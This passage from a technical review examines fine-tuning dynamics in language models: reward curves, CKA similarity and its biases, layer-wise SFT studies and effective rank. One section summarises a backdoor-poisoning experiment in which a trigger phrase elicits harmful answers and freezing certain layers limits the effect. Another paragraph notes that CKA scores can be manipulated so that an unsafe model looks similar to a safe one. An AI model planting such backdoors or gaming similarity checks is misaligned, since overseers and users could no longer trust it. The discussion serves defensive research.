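Zhang and colleagues did not compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which would require checking far more than 24 directions. In the sampled directions, the highest curvature in the trained models was roughly 43 to 57 times the lowest, counting only the part that comes from the model's linear response to weight changes. If the true ratio is similar, the theorem guarantees little at practical ranks. The measurements support the idea that higher ranks help optimization, but they don't confirm the formula.

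### Why a reward can rise and then fall

Unequal curvature can also explain why training sometimes seems to reverse. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems with two methods. One was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. The other was evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that earn more reward. With both methods, the reward rose, peaked and then fell under constant settings. Overfitting can't explain the fall, because they measured the reward on the training problems.

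Their explanation is that training quickly improves the weights in a few steep directions, while random noise in the updates slowly pushes them off course in many gentle ones. For a direction with curvature $\lambda$, they model the distance $x$ from the best value as

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,x_t + \alpha\sqrt{\kappa}\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $\alpha$ is now the step size, $\kappa$ the strength of the noise and $\varepsilon_t$ a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term pulls the weight towards its best value, and the second knocks it away. When $\alpha\lambda$ is small, the noise eventually costs about $\alpha\kappa/4$ of reward in every direction, whatever its curvature. But the cost takes longer to build up in gentle directions.

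Suppose there are 16 directions with curvature 1 and 112 with curvature 0.05, as in one of their simulations. Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.4$, and suppose the model starts 2 units below the maximum reward, with all the error in the steep directions. The average shortfall drops to 0.39 by step 18, then grows to 0.88 by step 100 and 1.28 by step 500. The reward peaks early and then declines for hundreds of steps. The landscape and the update rule never change, so the decline doesn't require a transition.

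Under the model, less noise should mean less decline. In evolution strategies, the noise falls as the number of random changes tried at each step increases. In the real runs, the timing of the peak and the depth of the decline varied systematically with that number. The pattern was similar but less regular with GRPO.

Liang and colleagues did not measure the full range of curvatures in these models, so they showed only that unequal curvature could have produced the decline. They acknowledge that the model might also drift into a different region of the landscape. Their other experiments indirectly support the idea that only a few directions are important. In Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trying more than about 30 to 40 random changes brought little further benefit. This is weak evidence by itself, because the expected best of a random sample usually improves more slowly as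 the sample grows. The stronger evidence is that larger models didn't need larger samples.

A simple experiment could help distinguish slow drift from a real reorganization. Researchers could continue training from a checkpoint after the decline, but with much less noise. The quadratic model predicts that the reward would then recover and pass its earlier peak. If the fine-tuned model had moved into a different and worse region, reducing the noise probably wouldn't be enough to restore the reward.

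## CKA: comparing a layer before and after fine-tuning

The strongest directions in a layer dominate the CKA score, so CKA can stay near 1 after fine-tuning has replaced ten of the layer's eleven directions, and it can drop to 0.33 when all eleven are still there. CKA can show in which layers the strong directions have changed, but the main fine-tuning studies that use it compare finished models, so they give little evidence of when the change happened.

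### From activations to a score

Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in 2019. Almost everyone uses the linear version, which takes two activation matrices, $X$ from the original model and $Y$ from the fine-tuned one. The rows of both matrices must correspond to the same inputs in the same order, but the matrices can have different numbers of columns.

The calculation starts by subtracting each column's mean, which moves the centre of each cloud of points to the origin. Multiplying each centred matrix by its transpose then gives the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

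$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

Here $\langle K, L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|K\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$.

The cross from the first section has inputs at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In its matrix of dot products, the first two inputs each have a dot product of 4 with themselves and −4 with each other. For the last two, these values are 1 and −1, and all other entries are zero. The squared entries add up to 68. If fine-tuning swaps the second and third inputs, the cloud looks the same, but the first input is now opposite the third instead of the second. The squared entries still add up to 68, while the products of matching entries from before and after the swap add up to 25, so CKA is 25/68, or 0.37.

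Centring makes a big difference here. Without it, the same swap would score 0.98 if both clouds sat 10 units further to the right, because the shared offset would dominate every dot product. Centring also means that CKA can't detect a shift that moves every input by the same amount.

Rotating a cloud or scaling it as a whole doesn't change CKA either. *POUR* (2025), a paper on removing learned information from models, proves both properties, and also proves that stretching single directions slightly changes CKA only slightly. Stretching the cross vertically by 10 per cent gives a CKA of 0.999 with the original, but doubling its height gives 0.86. Canonical correlation analysis, by contrast, gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation, including a stretch along one direction, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) explain in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment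 Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

### Strong directions dominate

Each direction in a layer gives every input one number, and these numbers form a pattern over the inputs. For example, one direction might have high values for questions and low values for statements. Rotation changes the directions but keeps the patterns' combined geometry, which is why it leaves CKA alone. In terms of patterns, CKA is

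$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the original layer's $i$-th main direction and $u_i$ is the corresponding pattern, scaled to length 1. The symbols $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ stand for the same things after fine-tuning. If a pattern and its variance stay the same, it adds its variance squared to the numerator. A direction with variance 100 therefore counts 10,000 times as much as one with variance 1.

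Suppose a layer has variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of ten others. Fine-tuning keeps the strong direction but replaces the ten weak ones with new orthogonal directions, uncorrelated with the old ones. The numerator of CKA is then 10,000 and the denominator is 10,010, so CKA is 0.999. If the strong direction tracked the length of a text and the weak ones tracked its subject, the layer would have lost the information about subject, but CKA would be only 0.001 below its maximum of 1.

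Now suppose the layer starts with eleven directions of variance 1, and fine-tuning raises the variance of one of them to 100. The numerator is 100 + 10 = 110, the denominator is $\sqrt{11} \times \sqrt{10{,}010}$, or about 332, and CKA is 0.33. But the layer has lost nothing that a linear readout could use, because dividing the activations along the enlarged direction by 10 would restore the original exactly.

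### Three kinds of comparison

Researchers use CKA to compare the same layer before and after fine-tuning, neighbouring layers of one model, or successive checkpoints of one run. A low score means something different in each case.

Comparing a layer before and after fine-tuning measures the total change between two finished models, so a score of 0.9 could come from a single jump or from thousands of small steps. Comparing neighbouring layers measures how much the model rearranges its representations of the inputs from one layer to the next. This comparison uses only one set of weights, so a sharp drop in similarity between two layers is a change across depth and doesn't show that anything changed sharply during training.

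Checkpoints are needed to find out when a layer changed. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) tracks CKA while networks train from scratch. The result depends on whether each checkpoint is compared with the start of the run or with the previous checkpoint. Suppose a layer has one dominant pattern, which turns 9 degrees between checkpoints until it is at right angles to the original. CKA is then the squared cosine of the angle. Between neighbouring checkpoints, it is always 0.98. Against the start, it falls from 1 to 0.90 over the first two intervals, from 0.65 to 0.35 over the middle two and from 0.10 to 0 over the last two. Someone who plotted only the comparison with the start might conclude that the layer changed fastest in the middle of the run, although it turned at a constant rate.

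Comparing neighbouring checkpoints avoids this, but the scores then depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. Saving half as many checkpoints would lower every score in the example from 0.98 to 0.90.

### Too few inputs for the number of dimensions

The swapped cross's score of 0.37 comes entirely from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which hold each input's dot product with itself. Those entries are always positive, so they raise CKA even if the layers have nothing in common. The problem grows with the number of dimensions, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Both Gram matrices are then almost diagonal, and the cosine between them is close to 1.

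Murphy and colleagues give a formula for the score of two unrelated random matrices. If both have $N$ rows and $P$ columns, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

With 1,000 inputs, the chance level is about 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. Murphy and colleagues also compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, but a debiased version correctly stayed near zero.

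Murphy and colleagues then compared image-recognition networks with recordings of human brain activity. Ordinary CKA was high even after they shuffled the brain data so that the recordings no longer matched the pictures. For magnetoencephalography recordings, shuffling did not change the score. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. When the data were in the correct order, it was slightly positive, but only for functional MRI.

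The simplest correction sets the diagonals to zero, which lowers the swapped cross from 0.37 to 0. Debiased CKA uses a more general estimator that also works for other versions of CKA. It ranges from −1 to 1 and needs no extra data, so there is little reason not to use it.

A second remedy is to measure the chance level directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one matrix many times, recalculate the similarity each time and take a high percentile of the results, such as the 95th, as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

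$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. With a threshold of 0.80, a CKA of 0.94 becomes 0.70. In their tests, this closely matched the analytical correction for CKA. They also show that the inflation persists when the two representations share a real signal, so a high score doesn't make the correction unnecessary.

The correction can change a study's conclusion. Earlier work found that vision and language models become more similar as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis for 204 pairs of models with 1,024 image–text pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45. Part of the original trend came from searching all pairs of layers for the best match, because deeper models have more pairs and so more chances of a high score. To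 correct for the search, they applied each shuffle to all layers and took the maximum again. A fine-tuning study that searches many layers and checkpoints for the lowest CKA needs a similar correction.

Shuffling provides a baseline for unrelated representations, but we already know that a fine-tuned layer is related to the original. The variation between runs would be a more useful baseline. If two runs with the same data in a different order give scores of 0.93 and 0.96, a difference of 0.02 between two methods is weak evidence that the methods differ.

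Scores also vary with the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models was stable across repeated samples of 10,000 images. Studies of language models often use far fewer inputs, though text may require a different number.

### Where supervised fine-tuning changes a model

In a layer-wise study of SFT, Zhao and colleagues found that the last layers changed most. They used released checkpoints of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because, they say, most others lack a version trained only with SFT. They took inputs from MMLU, GSM8K, WikiText, HumanEval (code problems), IFEval (instructions), MT-Bench (conversations) and ToxiGen (toxic and harmless statements).

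For the measures within a text, they used 100 inputs from each of four datasets. For the measures across texts, they usually used 1,000, but they must have used fewer for HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, and MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. The table lists their measures.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| CKA | How similarly the two models arrange the inputs |
| Cosine similarity | The angle between an input's activations in the two models |
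| Mean shift | The distance between the centres of the two clouds |
| Matrix entropy | How evenly the variance is spread over directions, within a text or across texts |
| Effective rank | Roughly how many directions the activations use |
| Rank deficiency | How far the rank falls short of its maximum |
| Spectral norm | The largest singular value |
| Condition number | The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest |
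| Sparsity | The share of activations within 0.01 of zero |
| Path curvature | How sharply the path through successive tokens turns |
| Weight change | How far the attention weights moved |

In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift was below 1 in most layers but exceeded 12 at the end of the network. The comparison uses only the models before and after fine-tuning, so the sharp drop across layers doesn't show whether the last layers changed suddenly or gradually during training.

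Some of the mean shift may reflect larger activations. The spectral norm rises above 500 in the last layers, and a shift of 12 matters less if the activations are large. Larger activations can't explain the lower CKA, because scaling the whole layer doesn't change CKA.

Most of the other measures looked almost the same before and after SFT. Both versions had a fairly stable middle section followed by a fall in effective rank over roughly the last fifth of the layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, effective rank fell from about 0.05 to less than 0.01. (The formula can't give a value below 1, so these figures must have been rescaled.) CKA could drop while effective rank barely changed because effective rank describes only the shape of one cloud, while CKA also depends on which input is where. Swapping two inputs in the cross left its shape unchanged but lowered CKA to 0.37.

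Zhao and colleagues used ordinary CKA, without debiasing, with 1,000 inputs for layers of 4,096 dimensions. The chance level depends on how evenly the variance is spread over those dimensions. If it were spread evenly over all of them, the chance level would be 0.80, and the calibration formula would turn scores of 0.98 and 0.94 into 0.90 and 0.70, so the change in the last layer would be much larger than it looks. In real activations, the variance is far from even. If it were spread equally over only about 50 directions, the chance level would be about 0.05 and the correction would barely change the scores.

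The bias might also have produced part of the drop, since the last layers use fewer directions and therefore have a lower chance level. It could have produced the whole drop only if the chance level in earlier layers were at least 0.67, which seems unlikely. The location of the drop is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Zhao and colleagues report that the drop was statistically significant across random seeds, but the models were already trained, so varying the seed doesn't test whether another SFT run would give the same result.

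In another experiment, they used each layer's output to predict the next token directly. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MMLU, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, then rose above 0.60 and fell to 0.52 by the last layer. They call this jump a phase transition, and it too is a change across depth. Earlier layers may contain much of the relevant information in a form that doesn't yet work as a prediction.

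The attention weights also changed more in later layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change rose from about 0.05 in early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. Its correlation with cosine similarity was −0.79, though much of that may be only because both vary with depth.

### Does tuning the middle layers work better?

Swapping layers is a more direct test of which ones matter. Zhao and colleagues swapped layers between the original and fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter models. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.001 when they swapped the first fifth of the layers and by 0.002 for the last fifth, and rose by 0.003 for the middle. Even with all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, the standard error of one score would be about 0.004, so these differences are weak evidence about which layers matter.

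The tuning experiment gave larger differences. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks and trained LoRA matrices in only some of them, while keeping the number of trained weights nearly constant. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | All layers | Best selection | Layers in the best selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28 | 37.5 | Second fifth |
| OLMo2-13B | 27 | 30 | Middle three fifths |
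| OLMo2-32B | 29 | 32 | Second and third fifths |

Tuning only the first fifth of the layers gave 22 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 25 per cent for the largest model. For the smallest model, tuning only the last fifth gave 13.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent from tuning all layers.

The 7-billion-parameter result is too large to be sampling noise. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, a score near 30 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 3-point gains in the larger models are less certain, especially because the researchers selected the best of several arrangements.

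All these scores are also surprisingly low. Kalra and colleagues found that OLMo-2 7B had already reached 58 per cent during mid-training, so the model probably did better before this fine-tuning than after it, although the two groups may have prompted it differently. Tuning the middle layers may therefore have damaged an existing skill less rather than taught a new one better.

Zhao and colleagues recommend the layers between 20 and 80 per cent of the model's depth, but their finer test supports a narrower range. They divided the 13-billion-parameter model into ten blocks and tuned one at a time on ToxiGen. Tuning the fifth block gave the highest accuracy, 0.477. Tuning the first or seventh gave 0.450, the eighth 0.422 and the last 0.382. On this task, no block past 60 per cent of the depth did better than the first.

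They also measured forgetting through perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity on IFEval was 14.53 for the original 13-billion-parameter model, 14.70 after LoRA in all layers and 14.54 after LoRA in the middle layers. This is consistent with less forgetting when LoRA is limited to the middle layers, but the comparison didn't control for how much each model learned.

The layers with the lowest CKA were therefore not the best ones to tune. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last layers overwrite old information while the middle layers combine it with new information. The tuning results fit this explanation, but the CKA scores don't test it, because a layer can score 0.94 whether it overwrote information or only amplified one direction.

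### Predicting which layers matter before fine-tuning

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, used CKA between neighbouring layers to predict which ones later fine-tuning would depend on. For each layer $\ell$ they averaged its CKA with the $k$ layers on either side:

$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k\\ j\neq 0}}^{k}\text{CKA}\left(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\right)$$

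In most experiments, $k$ was 2. A low $\delta_\ell$ means that the representation changes quickly around that layer. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the largest shifts were between the 8th and 14th of its 32 layers, with little change after the 15th. The pattern was similar on five datasets of instructions, questions and mathematics problems.

They then fine-tuned the model on each dataset and restored the original weights in five consecutive layers at a time. If the test loss rose a lot, fine-tuning had depended on those layers. Across five models that were already instruction-tuned, the rank correlation between $\delta_\ell$ and the resulting loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97, so layers with larger shifts tended to matter more.

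But for the LLaMA-2-7B base model, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15. This is a serious limitation for predicting the first round of SFT, which starts from a base model. The study included only one base model, so it isn't clear how general the failure is.

The correlations are also weaker evidence than their size suggests. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 28 groups of five consecutive layers, but neighbouring groups share four layers, so both curves are smooth and the points aren't independent. With groups of three layers, the correlation weakened from −0.84 to −0.70 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and from −0.84 to −0.64 on GSM8K.

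Liu and colleagues tested the prediction more directly by training only selected layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Training the five layers with the lowest $\delta_\ell$ reduced the test loss faster than training the five with the highest, and nearly matched training the whole model. The loss curves cover only about the first 50 steps on one dataset and 35 on another, so they show faster early learning but not necessarily a better final model.

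The freezing test used a backdoor attack, in which fine-tuning teaches a model to behave harmfully whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The training data contained 107 harmful instructions, half with the trigger and a harmful answer and half with no trigger and a safe answer. After one epoch, GPT-4 rated the models' responses, and the table shows the percentage that received the worst rating.

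| Training | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| No layers frozen | 35.0 | 22.0 | 74.3 |
| Five layers with the smallest shifts frozen | 17.7 | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| Five layers with the largest shifts frozen | 9.0 | 2.2 | 42.7 |

Freezing the layers with the largest shifts helped most in all three models. It also helped most with a different trigger in Phi-3-mini, where the figure was 67.7 per cent with nothing frozen, 46.7 with the smallest-shift layers frozen and 16.3 with the largest-shift layers frozen. Freezing the smallest-shift layers also helped considerably, although Liu and colleagues describe it as ineffective.

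Their two applications suggest that the selected layers may be the ones that learn fastest. If so, freezing them should slow all learning, including learning that the developer wants. To show that freezing specifically protects against backdoors, a study would have to compare models that had learned a harmless task equally well.

CKA may also add nothing to a simple rule about depth. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the layers with the largest shifts are in the first half of the model, and those with the smallest are mostly later. Choosing five layers at random from the same part of the model would be a fairer control. Zhao and colleagues also got their best results from middle layers, which had barely changed during SFT as measured by CKA. The studies therefore roughly agree on where to tune, even though their CKA scores single out different layers.

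Liu and colleagues also traced the shifts to a few strong directions by using canonical correlation analysis to compare the leading directions of neighbouring layers. The strongest direction stayed almost constant, but when they included the top three, the curve closely followed $\delta_\ell$ in most cases. With the top ten, the match disappeared. The formula for CKA gives reason to expect this when a few directions have most of the variance. A change confined to the weaker directions could easily have too little effect on CKA to be noticed.

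### Outliers and deliberate manipulation

A single input can dominate CKA, just as a single direction can. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* with two identical representations. They moved one input in one copy, which drove CKA almost to zero, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes. The classes of inputs remained as easy to separate as before.

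If 1,000 inputs have variance 1 in each of ten directions, a typical input is about 3 units from the centre. Moving one input 100 units in a new direction lowers CKA to about 0.30. Moving it 1,000 units instead lowers CKA below 0.01, although the other 999 inputs haven't moved relative to one another.

An outlier that both models share has the opposite effect and can hide real changes. This could matter for language models, since the first token in a text sometimes has far larger activations than the rest. When researchers average activations over tokens, the first token contributes more to the average for a short text than for a long one. The averages could then vary strongly with text length in both models, which would keep CKA near 1.

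An easy check is to recalculate CKA without the inputs farthest from the centre. If the score changes substantially, it reflects those inputs more than the layer as a whole. Another option is to measure the fraction of each input's nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. An outlier changes few neighbourhoods, however far away it is. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of this measure is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, or 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, regardless of the layer's width.

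Removing outliers doesn't protect against deliberate manipulation. Davari and colleagues also altered several layers of a network until their CKA scores matched values chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour hardly changed. A model trained to have high CKA with a safe model could therefore score well without being safe. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim at a CKA score, so such manipulation is a smaller concern when CKA is used only to observe a run.

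The remedy is to test what the layers do, as in model stitching. Researchers connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connection, and check whether the combined model still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA and finds CKA harder to interpret because its values have no intuitive meaning. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test without the added connection when they put original layers back into a fine-tuned model.

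Replacing CKA with another similarity score probably wouldn't solve the problem. The survey describes a benchmark that tested more than 20 such measures against differences in models' accuracy and predictions, and none was consistently best.

### Irrelevant noise

New activity that later layers ignore can also lower CKA. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) faced this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they wanted to train small networks from scratch to solve a task in a new way. If they had penalized CKA similarity, a network could have kept the usual solution in a few directions and added noise in the others.

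They model the original representation as $k$ useful directions, and the new one as the same directions, rotated, plus strong random noise in many others. For $P$ inputs, CKA then falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$. With 10 useful directions and 1,000 inputs, this limit is roughly 0.1, even though the useful part is intact. Weaker noise also lowers CKA substantially. Adding 100 noise directions to 10 useful ones, all with variance 1, gives a CKA of $\sqrt{10/110}$, or 0.30.

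Their remedy is to check how well a linear map can reconstruct the original activations from the new ones:

$$r^2 = 1 - \min_M \frac{\|YM - X\|^2}{\|X\|^2}$$

This score stays at 1 in the noise example, because the map $M$ can discard the extra directions. It also stays at 1 when fine-tuning raises one of eleven directions to variance 100. But predicting the new activations from the original ones would give a low score in the noise example, because the original layer contains no information about the noise.

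Linear prediction can also overstate how similar two layers are. When fine-tuning replaces ten weak directions and keeps the strong one, $r^2$ is still 100/110, or 0.91, because the strong direction accounts for 100 of the 110 units of variance. Calculating $r^2$ separately for each original direction shows the loss, giving 1 for the strong direction and 0 for the other ten. And with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can usually fit any target perfectly, so researchers have to fit it on one set of inputs and test it on another.

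## Effective rank: how many directions a representation uses

In the main study of effective rank during training, effective rank rose during SFT and fell during RLVR, but there is little evidence that these changes cause the accompanying differences in behaviour. Effective rank also depends heavily on which version of the formula researchers use and which matrix they apply it to, so figures from different papers often aren't comparable.

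### One layer, five answers

Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli defined effective rank in 2007. Their formula divides each singular value $\sigma_k$ of a matrix by the sum of all of them, which gives shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

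The effective rank is $n$ when the strength is spread equally over $n$ directions, and 1 when it is all in one direction. A 2023 paper on judging pretrained models gave the name RankMe to this kind of effective rank applied to activations.

Some papers compute effective rank from variances instead of singular values. Variances are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so strong directions count for more. For example, the layer from the CKA section has variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of ten others. The variances give one share of 0.91 and ten of 0.009, for an effective rank of 1.7. The singular values are in the ratio 10 to 1, so they give one share of 0.5 and ten of 0.05, for an effective rank of 6.3.

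Two related measures skip the entropy. If $\lambda_k$ are the variances, then

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

The table compares the measures on this layer and on a second layer with two equally strong directions.

| Measure | One strong and ten weak directions | Two equal directions |
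|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 11 | 2 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 6.3 | 2 |
| Effective rank from variances | 1.7 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.2 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1.1 | 2 |

The two versions of effective rank differ on which layer uses more directions. So if a paper reports that effective rank rose but doesn't say which version it measured, the other version may have fallen.

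### Activations, weights, updates and a setting

Studies also differ in what they measure the rank of. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measures activations. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activations into logits. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) and *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measure the weight update, which is the change in a weight matrix from fine-tuning.

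| Study | Matrix | Input to the formula | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Activations | Variances | Effective rank, under the name RankMe |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Unembedding matrix, with activations for comparison | Singular values | Effective rank as a share of its maximum |
| Kazakov and Javat | Weight update | Squared singular values | Effective rank, under the name participation ratio |
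| Cai and colleagues | Weight update | Singular values | Share of the update's size in its strongest direction |

LoRA has a rank too, but developers choose it before training. This nominal rank, $r$, is only an upper limit on the rank of the update.

We can infer little from an update's rank about how it changes the activations. Suppose a layer passes the cross from the first section through unchanged, so its activations have variances in the ratio 4 to 1 and an effective rank of 1.65. A rank-1 update that doubles the activations along the vertical direction makes the variances equal and raises the effective rank to 2. A different rank-1 update, which multiplies the activations along the horizontal direction by 10, lowers the effective rank from 1.65 to 1.02.

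### A "rank collapse" without a fall in rank

Kazakov and Javat illustrate how confusing the word can become. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR on difficult mathematics problems, starting from the base model without any SFT, and varied the nominal rank of LoRA. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Nominal rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

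Kazakov and Javat use "rank collapse" to mean that accuracy collapsed as the nominal rank went up, whereas in most other papers the phrase means that a matrix loses directions. Here the effective rank of the update rose with the nominal rank, from 4.7 at a nominal rank of 8 to 13.8 at 64 and 18.0 at 256. The failed update at 256 therefore used more directions than the working one at 64, but a smaller share of those available to it, 7 per cent compared with 22 per cent. Kazakov and Javat describe failed updates as concentrated in this sense.

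The drop is far too large to be noise. In a second run with another random seed, accuracy at a nominal rank of 64 was 73.8 per cent, and a rank of 256 failed again. But the threshold depends on the training setup. When Kazakov and Javat doubled the batch size, which also halved the number of training steps, accuracy at a rank of 64 fell below 9 per cent with both seeds. They used the same learning rate for every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning it separately could move the threshold. Another group reported no collapse at a rank of 128 with the same base model. The results also come from separate runs, so they don't show a sudden change within a single run. With the largest batches, accuracy in the failing runs stayed near zero throughout training.

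### The strongest direction in a reinforcement learning update

LoRA did as well with a nominal rank of 1 as with any higher rank, which suggests that RLVR may need only one direction in each weight matrix. Cai and colleagues found something similar in models trained without LoRA. For each weight matrix, they extracted the strongest singular direction of the update, scaled it to the size of the whole update, and added only this direction to the original model. On average, the resulting models reached 99 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy.

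The 99 per cent figure is a share of the trained model's accuracy, although the abstract describes it as a share of the improvement. If the original model scores 60 and the trained one 80, a model with 99 per cent of the trained accuracy scores 79.2 and keeps 96 per cent of the improvement. The result is still striking, and it comes from an intervention, since Cai and colleagues changed the weights and tested the resulting model.

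But the update is far from one-dimensional. In the reinforcement learning run in the table below, the strongest direction had only 19.3 per cent of the update's norm, so the experiment enlarged it about fivefold. If that share is typical of each matrix, the stable rank of the update is about $1/0.193^2$, or 27. When Cai and colleagues varied how much they enlarged the direction, accuracy rose quickly with its size and peaked when its norm was about 0.7 times that of the whole update. At its original size, the direction would probably recover less of the accuracy gain.

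They also report that SFT lacks this property. The table shows their results for several training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO) and distillation. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one, using either existing answers (offline) or the trained model's own (online).

| Training method | Average norm of the update | Share in the strongest direction (%) | Accuracy with that direction alone, relative to full training (%) |
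|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 19.3 | 100 |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4 | 62.3 |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 10.5 | 56.4 |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6 | 1.5 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the norm of the update grows, but it doesn't follow the update's share in its strongest direction, since offline distillation has the second-highest share and the lowest accuracy. The size of the update may therefore explain the contrast better than its rank. Enlarging one direction of a huge update can break the model, and almost certainly did so with SFT. A reinforcement learning run from the same base model scored 62 per cent on this benchmark after only a twentieth of its training, so the base model probably scores well above 2.5 per cent. A fairer test would compare SFT and reinforcement learning updates of the same size.

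Cai and colleagues also claim that the strongest direction moves along a nearly straight line during training. They fitted accuracy to the direction's position at successive checkpoints and report an average $R^2$ of 0.914. This is weak evidence, because with thousands of dimensions and few checkpoints, the same kind of fit would give an $R^2$ of about 0.99 for a random walk if accuracy rose steadily.

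Their extrapolations are more convincing. Using checkpoints from the first 40 per cent of a run, they predicted the strongest direction at the end of training and added it to the base model. With one algorithm, the resulting model averaged 53.3 on six benchmarks, against 46.3 for the checkpoint at 40 per cent and 53.4 for the fully trained model. With two other algorithms, the method closed roughly half to two-thirds of the gap between that checkpoint and the fully trained model. A useful control would be to multiply the whole early update by a constant, since this might also raise the score without predicting any direction.

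### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues studied activations instead, and most of their evidence comes from pretraining. They analysed checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and kept the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage. They chose the final token because its activations determine the model's next-token prediction and because only that position can draw on the whole passage.

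Besides effective rank, they measured how fast the variances decline from the strongest direction to the weakest. They assume a power law, in which the variance of the $i$-th direction is

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

A larger exponent $\alpha$ means a steeper decline and fewer directions in use. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is about 430 when $\alpha = 1$ and about 5 when $\alpha = 2$. Halving the number of dimensions while keeping $\alpha = 1$ lowers the effective rank to about 280, so $\alpha$ is better for comparing models of different widths.

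The loss fell almost continuously, but effective rank went down, up and down again. Li and colleagues divide pretraining into three phases accordingly:

| Phase | Effective rank | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Fell rapidly | The learning rate was rising to its peak |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Rose two- to threefold | The model's predictions came to resemble the statistics of short phrases |
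| "Compression-seeking" | Fell | Accuracy on trivia questions rose |

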